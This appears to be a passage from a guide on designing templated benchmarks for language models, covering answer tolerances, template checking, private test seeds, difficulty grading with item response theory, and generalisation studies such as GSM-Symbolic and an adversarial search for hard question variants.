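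In the tax template, for example, someone who doesn't know about the adjustment for unpaid tax will give the tax expense as the answer. If the expense is $40,000 and the tax owed grows by $1,500, the correct answer is $38,500, and $40,000 is only 3.9% too high. If the program draws all permitted combinations equally often, this mistake would be marked correct in about 14% of variants. With a 1% tolerance, the figure would be about 2%. Some of those variants remain because the constraint allows equal start and end values, which makes the adjustment zero. Requiring a larger change would remove these variants.

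A tight tolerance, however, requires a precise answer key. One of FinChain's advanced templates rounds the interest rate for each period to four decimal places before compounding it. At 3.05% a year, compounded monthly, the monthly rate is 0.2542%, but the program rounds it to 0.0025, or 0.25%. On $8,000 over three years, the program calculates $752.41 in interest, when the correct figure is $765.52. This 1.7% difference falls within a 5% tolerance, but a 1% tolerance would mark the correct answer wrong. The evaluator should round only the final answer, or tell the model where to round.

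EngTrace accepts an answer within 0.2% of the correct value. It also allows a difference of one unit in the last digit shown, up to a limit of 1% if the model has rounded heavily. For the invoice, these rules would accept 283 euros, rounded from 282.67, and still reject all the mistakes in the table. But any percentage tolerance will accept a one-day miscount if the delay is long enough. At 0.2%, this happens when the delay is longer than 500 days, so money questions are better scored to the cent.

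### FinChain and EngTrace

The two projects built their templates in different ways.

| | FinChain | EngTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58 topics in 12 areas of finance | 42 topics in five branches of engineering |
| Templates | 290, five for each topic | 150, thirty for each branch |
| Writing | A language model helped draft them and experts edited them | Experts wrote them by hand |
| Review | One expert for most templates | Three experts for every template |
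| Problems found | Faults in 29 templates | At least one expert rejected 22 templates in the first round |
| Questions used to test models | 2,900 | 2,250 |

For FinChain, Xie and colleagues first chose topics, such as compound interest, with help from a language model and financial experts. Each topic has two basic templates, two intermediate ones and one advanced one. Every template is a short Python program that generates a question together with its worked solution, so each step can be scored automatically. FinChain combines the scores for the steps and the final answer in a single measure.

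Some questions in the early drafts left out a value that the solution needed, asked for two answers at once, or depended on the conventions of a particular country. After correcting these faults, the researchers gave the templates to ten reviewers, seven graduate students and three people from the financial industry. All ten reviewed the same 20 templates to agree on standards, and then each of the other 270 went to a single reviewer. The most common faults were in units, rounding or the way the solution showed numbers (12 templates) and in clarity (9). Five templates used the wrong formula.

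Engineering experts wrote EngTrace's templates from standard textbooks and took physical constants from published tables. Many of the templates' constraints keep the problems physically realistic. For example, customers must join a queue more slowly than staff can serve them, because otherwise the queue would grow forever and have no average length.

Testing several variants of each template showed that many models could solve a type of problem but not reliably, which a single question per template would have hidden. The 11 models scored between 80.8% (gpt-oss-20b) and 98.8% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). No model failed all 15 variants of more than five templates, but the share of templates on which a model solved every variant ranged from 31% to 90%.

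Gull and colleagues also ran an open-book test on three of the models. Supplying the equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 percentage points but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Experts who read wrong answers from those two models attributed most of them to calculation slips. Missing formulas therefore seem to explain few of the stronger models' remaining failures on textbook engineering problems.

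### Checking a template

The first check is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the template's code on inputs with known answers. The invoice's original amount, rate and dates should give the three answers already worked out by hand, one for each convention. Other tests can check relationships, such as whether doubling the amount doubles the interest, give or take a cent of rounding.

Automated checks should cover many variants because some faults are rare. If a fault affects a share p of variants, the chance that k random variants include at least one faulty one is:

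chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a fault appears in 2% of a template's variants, someone who reads five variants has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a program that checks 500 has a chance above 99.9%. Gull and colleagues ran each of their templates 500 times. Their program checked that every printed calculation was correct and that the template produced the same question again from the same starting point.

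Such a check can't detect a wrong formula that the program applies consistently, so the evaluator also needs an independent second solver. Ideally, someone who has not seen the template's code writes this solver, and it reads its values from the finished documents instead of from the first program's variables. It will then fail if the invoice omits the due date, whereas the first program would still produce an answer because it already has the date in memory. When the two answers differ, the evaluator has to find out which is wrong.

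A person can also act as the second solver. In EngTrace, each expert solved one variant of every template by hand before seeing the program's solution. Of 504 answers that could be compared, 45 differed from the program's by more than 1%, and the expert then rejected the item in 44 of those cases.

Boundary cases need deliberate tests, because random draws may miss them. The invoice template has several:

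- payment on the due date, for which the interest should be zero
- a period that includes 29 February
- a period that runs into the next year
- a due date or payment date on the 31st

The last case is the reason for limiting the dates to days 1 to 27. The 30/360 convention has several versions with different rules for the ends of months. From 15 March to 31 May, the US version gives 76 days and the European version 75. An evaluator who wants to test such dates has to name the version.

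Experts should then read a sample of finished variants, because a question can have a correctly computed answer and still be unrealistic. To test their reviewers, Gull and colleagues added four templates with deliberate errors to each branch's set, and all 15 experts rejected all four in their branch. Language models were less dependable. Three of them screened the templates first and, after revisions, passed 147 of the 150, but a majority of the experts assigned to each template then rejected 15 of those. FinChain used only one reviewer for most templates, which is riskier. Of the 22 EngTrace templates that at least one expert rejected, seven were rejected by only one of the three, so a single reviewer might have approved them.

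The planted errors were all wrong numbers, such as a faulty constant or sign, so they don't show whether experts notice ambiguous wording. One way to look for ambiguous wording is to give several people and strong models the same variants without the answer key. If they agree on an answer that differs from the key, the question may have a second reasonable reading. In the invoice template, the clause excluding the payment date rules out one such reading.

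### Keeping the questions private

An evaluator can keep test questions out of a model's training data by publishing sample questions from one random seed and testing models with another seed that stays private. The seed is a number that determines which values the program draws, so each seed gives a repeatable set of variants, different from those of other seeds.

Other people then have to trust that the evaluator didn't choose a seed that favours a particular model. Gull and colleagues published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of their private seed and of each question. Nobody can work out the seed from its hash, but once the researchers release the seed, anyone can regenerate the questions and check them against the published hashes.

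A private seed protects only the values that fill the template. Sommer and Arendasy warn that a leaked template compromises every question it can generate. Someone with the invoice template could train a model on thousands of similar invoices, and the model's score would then be weak evidence of its ability on other financial tasks. Keeping some templates private, as well as the seed, gives better protection.

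### What templates cannot express

A template works only if a program can compute the answer. EngTrace's problems resemble exam questions for this reason, and Gull and colleagues leave open-ended design to future work. Xie and colleagues likewise say that FinChain doesn't cover qualitative or strategic judgement, such as assessing a company's risks. FinChain's questions also supply all the necessary numbers in a few sentences, so they don't test whether a model can find those numbers in a long report.

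The invoice template can test whether a model calculates the interest correctly, but not the model's judgment about whether the supplier should waive the interest to keep a good customer or whether a court would enforce the clause. Even if an evaluator put the relevant facts into slots, experts may reasonably disagree about the answer, and a program can't settle that.

Open-ended questions need a different kind of checking. For *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions from industrial documents, including some that ask for a diagnosis or recommendation in free text. No program could compute the right answers, so reviewers had to inspect the questions. They removed 2,222, including 745 that a reader could answer only with the source document.

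Even in a numerical task, a correct result doesn't prove that the model understood the rule. Gull and colleagues took 60 correct answers and inserted a misstated rule into the reasoning behind each. Their automatic checks of numbers detected none of these errors, and four language models each identified at most about a third. A model might state that the euro money market uses a 365-day year, then divide by 360 and give the right amount of interest. The template would mark the answer correct, and only someone reading the explanation would notice the error.

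## How is difficulty graded?

Evaluators divide questions into difficulty levels to find out where a model begins to fail. The structural parameters of a question template set these levels. But a setting that looks harder to the writer may be no harder for a model, so evaluators have to test the levels before relying on them.

### Designed, judged and observed difficulty

Designed difficulty comes from a question's settings, such as the number of invoices in a file. Judged difficulty is a rating, usually by experts. Observed difficulty is how often people or models get the question wrong. These measures often give different results.

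Expert ratings are expensive to collect, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that they mainly reflect how hard people find a question. A French trivia test in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) shows that this can be a poor guide to how hard a question is for models. Models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. But on the six topics that were hardest for models, they scored close to chance at every level, while the scores of five French speakers fell gradually as the level rose. A model may get even beginner questions wrong if its training data contained little about the topic.

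Difficulty ratings by a model aren't a reliable substitute for ratings by human experts. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a set of quantum physics questions, experts rated most questions 2 or 3 out of 5. A version of GPT-5 spread its ratings about evenly over levels 2 to 4, perhaps because it couldn't tell those levels apart.

Difficulty levels assigned in advance can also fail to predict accuracy. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on Indian financial regulation in which annotators labelled 160 questions easy, 182 medium and 64 hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of 12 models, most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dropped from 83.1% to 68.8%. With only 64 hard questions, the margin of error at that level is about 11 percentage points, so chance may partly explain why the other nine models didn't show the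 same pattern.

Observed difficulty has a different weakness: it depends on who takes the test. A question that 40% of small models answer correctly may be trivial for a frontier model. Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, reduces this problem by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) explains that when such a model fits well, its difficulty estimates depend much less on the group tested.

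### Why failures alone are circular

The simplest way to grade questions is to label those that models fail "hard". Models then do worse on hard questions by definition, so the labels can't explain why they do worse.

Chance also affects the labels. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 equally difficult questions. It fails about 200, and the evaluator labels those hard and the rest easy. On the answers used for labelling, the model scores 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones. If it answers all the questions again, it will score about 80% on both groups.

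Errors in the answer key are also concentrated at the hard level. If the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and a model fails those 30 along with 70 others, the questions with wrong answers in the key make up 3% of the test but 30% of the hard level.

Some benchmarks remove questions that are easy for models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this by using one model to filter questions and then scoring others. On two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest filters lowered every model's accuracy to between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change the ranking. The filtered questions could also be unfairly hard for models that shared a base with the filtering model.

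*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular to score models on questions chosen using their own answers. It describes a remedy in which researchers chose questions using models from half of the developers and scored models from the other half. An evaluator who uses templates can avoid most of the problem by setting difficulty levels in advance and using models' failures only to check them.

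### Settings for each demand

A useful setting raises one demand and leaves the others alone. The table gives examples for the invoice task.

| Demand | Setting | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Document length | A one-page contract | The same clause in a 40-page contract |
| Extraction | Distractors | No other invoices | Four invoices with similar numbers and dates |
| Counting | Number of matches | Three late invoices to count | Twenty late invoices to count |
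| Calculation | Size of the numbers | 12,000 euros | 12,347.61 euros |
| Calculation | Number of steps | Interest in euros | Interest converted into dollars at a stated rate |
| Domain knowledge | Rarity | A convention used in many markets | A convention used in one small market |
| Domain knowledge | Exceptions | Dates in the middle of a month | Dates on the 31st, which some conventions treat specially |

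Changing one difficulty setting often changes another. Four extra invoices make a file longer as well as more confusing, so the easier version should contain unrelated pages of the same length. Rarity is the hardest setting to control because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. An evaluator can count how often a convention appears in a large public collection of texts, but the count is only a rough guide.

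Longer sentences and rarer words are poor ways to raise difficulty. According to *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), earlier research found that the surface complexity of a medical exam question is a relatively weak predictor of how hard candidates find it.

### A four-level ladder for the invoice

The ladder below uses the template's 15 June variant, in which the customer pays 106 days late and interest accrues as on the euro money market. Each level keeps the previous level's changes and adds one more.

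| Level | Change | Demand raised | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The amount is 12,000 euros, the contract explains the convention, and the file includes four unrelated letters | None | 282.67 euros |
| 2 | The amount becomes 12,347.61 euros | Calculation | 290.85 euros |
| 3 | Four other invoices of the same length replace the letters | Extraction | 290.85 euros |
| 4 | The contract says only that interest accrues as on the euro money market | Domain knowledge | 290.85 euros |

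If a model's accuracy drops sharply between levels 3 and 4, the cause is probably missing knowledge of the convention. If it drops between levels 1 and 2, the likely cause is arithmetic, and giving the model a calculator should remove the drop. The evaluator should use the same invoices at all four levels to keep the questions paired.

The size of each drop can depend on the order of the changes, as it did with the rule and the calculator. Applying each change on its own to level 1 would show whether the order matters. The three changes can be combined in eight ways, and the ladder uses four of them.

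An evaluator can easily change several demands by accident. Suppose the 8% rate rises to 9% on 1 May. Interest on the 12,000-euro invoice is then 162.67 euros for the first 61 days and 135.00 euros for the other 45, a total of 297.67 euros. The change lengthens the calculation, but it also requires the model to find a second rate and the date it starts, and to count two periods instead of one. If accuracy falls, the evaluator won't know which of these caused it.

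### Do more steps make a question harder?

Many benchmarks grade difficulty by the number of steps. In FinChain, the collection of financial question templates, solutions average 2.01 steps at the basic level, 2.97 at the intermediate level and 3.90 at the advanced level. Xie and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave clearly fewer correct final answers at the advanced level. The drop was much steeper for two smaller specialist models, Mathstral (mathematics) and Fin-R1 (finance).

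Part of this pattern would appear even if every step were equally hard, because small error rates compound over several steps. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it will solve about 90%, 86% and 82% of the questions at the three levels. At 80% per step, the figures are 64%, 52% and 42%, so the weaker model's score falls more from the first level to the third.

FinChain's harder templates add new ideas as well as extra steps. A basic question asks for the interest on a deposit. An intermediate one gives the final balance, so the solver has to work backwards to the original deposit. An advanced one adds a second deposit partway through, which earns interest only for the remaining years. The results can't show whether the extra steps or the new ideas made these questions harder.

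### CreditCardQA

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines several features of a question at once. Its benchmark, CreditCardQA, has 1,800 questions about 27 credit card agreements. The prompt includes the full agreement, typically about 9,000 words, so the models don't have to remember its terms.

Each question comes with a solution written as a list of operations, which lets the researchers count the steps. The median is three. In one question with eight operations, a person wants to know how much cash they can withdraw on a card now if they will repay $200 in 15 days. The card charges a 5% fee on cash withdrawals and 29.24% annual interest, so the most they can withdraw is $188.

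When 11 models answered by writing Python programs, with a tolerance of 0.2%, their accuracy ranged from 66.5% (Mistral Small) to 72.4% (GPT-5). When they reasoned in words, it ranged from 61.1% to 70.5%. With programs and a 5% tolerance, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored highest, at 79.2%. Stronger models have since replaced most of these models.

Giving the model less text didn't make the questions easier. On a sample of 140 questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.5% with the full agreement and 72.9% with only eight excerpts supplied by a search system. The difference is about four questions, but the excerpts sometimes left out a condition or exception that the answer depended on.

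The researchers also examined 50 of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers by hand. An answer could contain more than one type of error.

| Error | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or contract rule | 35 (70%) | Using the interest rate for purchases on a cash withdrawal |
| Missed condition | 27 (54%) | Ignoring a minimum fee |
| Unnecessary steps | 9 (18%) | Adding interest to a fixed fee |
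| Wrong calculation or date | 7 (14%) | Giving a 31-day month 30 days |
| Misunderstood question | 4 (8%) | Giving the interest instead of the total owed |

Hiray and colleagues attribute the most common error to a lack of financial understanding. Since the model was given the agreement, many of these mistakes are failures to apply rules rather than failures of recall. A model with only 24 billion parameters scored within six points of GPT-5, possibly because all the models failed the same unclear or faulty questions, but the audit had no category for errors in the answer key.

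### Which features made the questions hard?

To find out, Hiray and colleagues used logistic regression on GPT-OSS-120B's answers. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds of a correct answer while the others stay the same. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The model is:

log(odds of a correct answer) = sum of (coefficient × feature) + an adjustment for the agreement

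These five features had statistically significant effects:

| Feature | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| The solution compares values | −1.334 | −74% |
| The solution branches ("if ... then") | −0.595 | −45% |
| The question is in the third person | −0.550 | −42% |
| The question contains an amount of money | −0.495 | −39% |
| Each additional step | +0.332 | +39% |

For a question that the model would otherwise answer correctly 80% of the time, a comparison lowers the chance to about 51%. An additional step raises it to about 85%.

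Template writers may change a question's difficulty through wording that looks superficial. Using "the cardholder" instead of "I" seems to have had this effect. Hiray and colleagues suggest that first-person questions are closer to the requests that models see in training.

Their explanation for the last row is that a solution with many steps often makes the model apply the contract's conditions explicitly, whereas a short question may lead it to use a default rule. They don't conclude that longer questions are easier.

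The way steps were counted may also be part of the explanation. In the cash withdrawal example, two of the eight operations only turn a percentage into a decimal. The regression also included the number of references in a solution, which probably means how often a step uses an earlier result. Each reference lowered the odds by about 17%, although this estimate was not quite significant. Most added steps use an earlier result, so a typical one would multiply the odds by 1.39 × 0.83, an increase of only about 15%.

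Comparisons had a large effect, but taking the larger or smaller of two amounts had almost none, although it also requires a comparison. About a fifth of all answers are categories rather than numbers, such as whether a minimum fee or a percentage applies. If these are more common among comparison questions, the answer format may explain some of the difference. The regression covers one model and leaves most of the variation in its answers unexplained.

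A step count is a poor measure of difficulty when a question mixes different kinds of steps. An invoice contract might raise the interest rate to 10% for payments more than 90 days late. This rule adds one comparison and almost no arithmetic, but it may be harder for a model than converting the result into dollars. Evaluators should record comparisons, conditions and exceptions separately, and use step counts only for questions that repeat the same kind of operation.

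### The linear logistic test model

Educational testing has a standard method for estimating how much each feature adds to a question's difficulty. It builds on the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = e^(θ − β) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − β))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%.

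The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, calculates an item's difficulty from its features. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, give this formula:

β = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + ... + c

Each η is the difficulty that one feature or operation contributes, and c is a constant. Each q is a weight from a skill map, often 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*, the weight is the number of times the solution uses an operation.

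Suppose that the constant for the invoice ladder is −1.5. An awkward amount adds 0.4, four distractors add 0.6, and an unexplained convention adds 1.2. A model with an ability of 1 would get these invented results:

| Level | Difficulty | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 92% |
| 2 | −1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1 | 89% |
| 3 | −1.1 + 0.6 = −0.5 | 82% |
| 4 | −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 | 57% |

The formula also predicts results for questions that the evaluator hasn't tried. A question with an awkward amount and an unexplained convention but no distractors would have a difficulty of 0.1 and an accuracy of about 71%. If the model scores only 50% on such questions, the combination probably adds more difficulty than the sum of the two features' separate effects, and the formula needs an extra term for it. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* includes such terms for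 fractions combined with particular arithmetic operations.

With only one model, ability is constant, and the method becomes a logistic regression like the one for CreditCardQA. Its coefficients have the opposite signs because they measure difficulty instead of success, so a comparison would add 1.33 to a question's difficulty.

The method assumes that each test-taker has a single ability. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it therefore can't produce a skill profile, which requires modeling several abilities per test-taker.

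### How well do features predict difficulty?

Predictions of difficulty work best when writers design the questions around the features used to predict it. Sommer and Arendasy report correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between predicted and observed difficulty for several kinds of automatically generated questions. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) cites research on a reading test for American teachers in which features such as sentence structure and required knowledge explained about 65% of the differences in difficulty.

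A high correlation between predicted and observed difficulty can be misleading when a test has few questions. Baghaei and Hohensinn took an English listening test with 23 questions and six proposed mental processes, and replaced its skill map with 1,000 random ones. The random maps produced an average correlation of about 0.5. The experts' map reached 0.85, better than at least 95% of the random ones. For a reading test, the experts' map reached 0.72, which didn't meet this standard. Evaluators can run the same check on their own skill maps.

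Features are much less useful for predicting difficulty when questions weren't designed around them. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) applied a version of the model to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, using answers from 1,000 open models. Nine features of the text, including sentence structure and word rarity, explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Even a language model given each full question and its options could predict only about 13% of the variation.

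The link between the features and difficulty also varied by subject. Questions with more names and other specific entities tended to be harder in science and mathematics, but not in other subjects. A setting that makes finance questions harder may not make law questions harder.

Even well-designed questions vary in difficulty within a level. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* reports that some puzzles requiring the same operations differed in difficulty, possibly because some used smaller increments. Each level should therefore include many variants.

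### Checks on a difficulty ladder

Accuracy should fall from each level to the next by more than chance would explain. If a model scores 82% on one level and 78% on the next, with 200 separate questions at each, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the levels may be equally hard. Accuracy doesn't have to fall at every level for every model. For example, a model that knows the euro money market's convention should do about as well at level 4 of the invoice ladder as at level 3.

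The order of the levels should also hold across models. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Arena*, tested 21 models on 2,919 tasks, most of them with difficulty levels. The benchmark focuses on models that choose between given options quickly, without reasoning in writing. On recognising what a user wants, most models did worse on hard tasks than on medium ones, but five did better:

| Model | Medium | Hard |
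|---|---|---|
| GLiDE | 84 | 76 |
| Jev API 1.14 | 78 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78 | 82 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 42 | 64 |
| Laya | 7 | 30 |

GPT-6 Sol's difference is small enough to be chance, but Laya's is much larger. The two levels may require different skills, so a single scale from easy to hard may not describe them well.

Finally, the scores must leave room to rise and fall. GPT-6 Sol scored 100 at all four levels of mathematics in SO-Arena, so these levels can't show where it begins to fail. Laya scored 1, 1 and 0 at the three levels of tool use, which is too low to show how difficulty affects its performance. In multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing, such as 25% with four options. A set of levels for models of very different strength needs some that the weakest can pass and some that the strongest fail.

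Difficulty levels with the same name aren't comparable across fields unless the evaluator has calibrated them. Li and colleagues warn that a hard task in one domain may not be as difficult as a hard task in another. A model that scores 60% on hard law questions and 80% on hard finance questions isn't necessarily better at finance than at law.

When a ladder fails these checks, it is better to change the settings, generate new variants and test them, preferably on models that weren't used in the revision. The evaluator shouldn't simply move questions between levels until the scores fall in order, because the labels would then depend on the failures they are supposed to explain.

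## Does the model generalise across similar scenarios?

A difficulty ladder shows how hard a question a model can answer, but not whether it can also answer similar ones. A correct answer about one invoice could come from memory, a lucky guess, or a method that works for any late payment. An evaluator can tell these apart by changing the question in stages and recording where accuracy falls.

### Four distances from a solved question

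Suppose a model has correctly answered the template's 15 June variant, which has an invoice for 12,000 euros, interest at 8% a year and a contract that explains how to count the days. The table shows four levels of difference from that question, from smallest to largest.

| Distance | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Another customer owes 18,500 euros at 7%, due on 9 April and paid on 20 August | 478.43 euros |
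| New wording or layout | The original values appear in an email and a table instead of a contract clause and an invoice | 282.67 euros |
| New scenario, same method | A tenant pays 12,000 euros of shop rent late, and the lease charges interest in the same way | 282.67 euros |
| Same skill, another profession | A pharmacist counts how many days a patient took a medicine, from 1 March up to but not including 15 June | 106 days |

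If a model still succeeds with new names and numbers, it is unlikely to have just memorised the answer. If it fails, it may have memorised the original answer, or the new numbers may just be harder to multiply.

If accuracy falls only when the layout changes, the model probably has trouble extracting information. The disguised languages and invented words described earlier change the wording too, but they also remove familiar vocabulary.

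Questions about interest on late invoices, late rent and overdue loans form a scenario family, a set of situations that need the same method but differ in wording, documents or setting. A model that solves the invoice question but not the rent question may have linked the method to the word "invoice". The evaluator can check this by adding the interest formula to the rent question. If the model then succeeds, it can carry out the method but had failed to identify that the rent question required it.

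The pharmacist's question and the invoice question have only one skill in common, counting days. If the model answers both correctly, that suggests the skill is general. A wrong answer to the pharmacist's question is harder to interpret, because a question from another profession may require other knowledge. The question therefore has to state all the information needed to work out the count.

Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, compared six models on 1,000 American bar exam questions and 240 tests of logic and probability. They concluded that legal skill transferred only weakly to general reasoning. The evidence is weak because the two tests don't isolate a shared skill, and with six models even a correlation of 0.8 isn't statistically significant. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also old. Matched questions with the same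 dates in each profession would give a clearer answer.

A question in a new scenario can be harder for reasons other than its distance from the original. *GSM-Agent* (2025) took school arithmetic problems and made models collect the facts through tool calls instead of reading them in the question. The arithmetic was still at school level, but the new format added a search task. The best model, o3, solved only 68% of the problems, and Llama-4-Scout solved 13%.

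### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) is the best-known test of the first distance, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It drew on GSM8K, a public collection of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems that was so popular by 2024 that many models had probably seen some of its test questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. The 5,000 variants formed 50 tests, each with one variant from every template.

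They gave the tests to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last column comes from a separate set of variants that contain an irrelevant statement.

| Model | 100 original questions | Average on variants | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
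| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Across the 50 tests, the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

In one question with an irrelevant statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

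Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

### The dispute over the statistics

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that most of these differences could be due to chance. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question will often score between 72% and 88% on a 100-question test. Gaps of 12 or 15 points among 50 such tests are therefore unsurprising.

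Three of the 25 models had average scores on the variants that were significantly lower than their original scores, one had a significantly higher average, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results are doubtful because the published table gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, although the original scores differ within each pair. The table may repeat one model's results in the other's row.

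Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven models together, one from each of seven groups, and found weak evidence of an overall drop. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real drop) was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest.

Some of the variants may also have been harder than the originals. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate addition test to estimate that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points. Its score fell by 5.9 points across all the templates, but the researchers examined only the toy template, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

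In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drop was significant for nearly all the models. But their test treated the original score as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. They accepted that the differences weren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but argued that someone who understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so a model's failures on renamed versions of questions it had solved are themselves evidence of weak reasoning.

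A fairer comparison treats the original questions as one more test alongside the 50 generated ones, because all 51 use the same 100 problems. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the generated tests had a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 3 points, and its score on the original questions was 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Phi-3.5-mini's original score was 1.7 standard deviations above its average, and GPT-4o's was close to its average. Some models therefore probably did better on the published questions, but this comparison can't show whether they had memorised the questions or just found the smaller numbers in them easier.

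In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and recorded every answer. Their statistical analysis let difficulty vary by template. Only eight models showed a significant change, and in four of those the effect disappeared once they controlled for the size of the numbers.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the worked examples first listed the known quantities, which suggests it had trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral. A drop on variants therefore isn't enough to diagnose memorisation.

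### Do newer models still fail?

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test of irrelevant statements with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions for this test were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 variants. Across these variants, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each statement was irrelevant and approved only 117 of them. On the questions containing these, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. One approved statement described a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, more than the question asked about. A rejected one mentioned that bags had held 8 kg each the previous season, which a reader might reasonably use.

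Both studies tested GPT-4o, so the smaller drop can't be due only to better models. Many of the new statements were ambiguous, and the originals may be too. The filter may also have kept the easiest questions, and a second model that checked the statements approved 36% of them instead of 12%. An invoice test needs the same care, because a seemingly irrelevant note that the supplier "usually allows ten extra days" could change the date interest starts.

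Newer models also seem less affected by changes of wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on the same 100 problems. Changes to the format or phrasing had little effect on the two stronger models. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting text.

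### Searching for hard variants

Randomly chosen variants may miss the ones on which a model performs worst. In the LPDS study of May 2026, Mondorf and colleagues deliberately searched for these. They took 100 templates each from GSM-Symbolic, FinChain (finance) and EngTrace (engineering) and generated 1,000 variants per template, or 100,000 questions per dataset. They tested seven older open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

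To measure how hard a variant was for a particular model, they first collected up to 200 of the model's correct solutions for each template, then measured how far each new solution was from these. One measure counted the edits needed to turn one text into another. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, compared the model's internal activations and allowed for the normal variation among correct solutions.

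The second measure predicted errors fairly well. The researchers compared pairs of wrong and right solutions to variants of the same template. For Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong solution was farther from the reference solutions in 80% of pairs in GSM-Symbolic, 74% in FinChain and 78% in EngTrace, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The search then proceeded as follows:

1. Start with one variant and change one slot at a time, such as a name or a number. Add some random variants so that the search doesn't get stuck.
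2. Estimate the difficulty of each candidate cheaply from the question alone, and choose 16 candidates for each variant under consideration. Pick some of these at random, because the estimate is rough.
3. Have the model solve the chosen candidates and measure the distance of each solution.
4. Keep the 16 hardest variants found so far and repeat, for 15 rounds in total.

After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the variants the search kept had fallen to 0% on the median GSM-Symbolic template. Across all the variants the search examined, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 9.0% lower than on the original GSM8K questions, compared with 2.2% lower on the same number of random variants. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. The fivefold difference mentioned earlier was the largest. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, dropping only 2.3% under the search.

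FinChain and EngTrace templates don't come from a fixed set of original questions, so Mondorf and colleagues compared error rates on these templates instead. The search again found harder variants than random sampling did.

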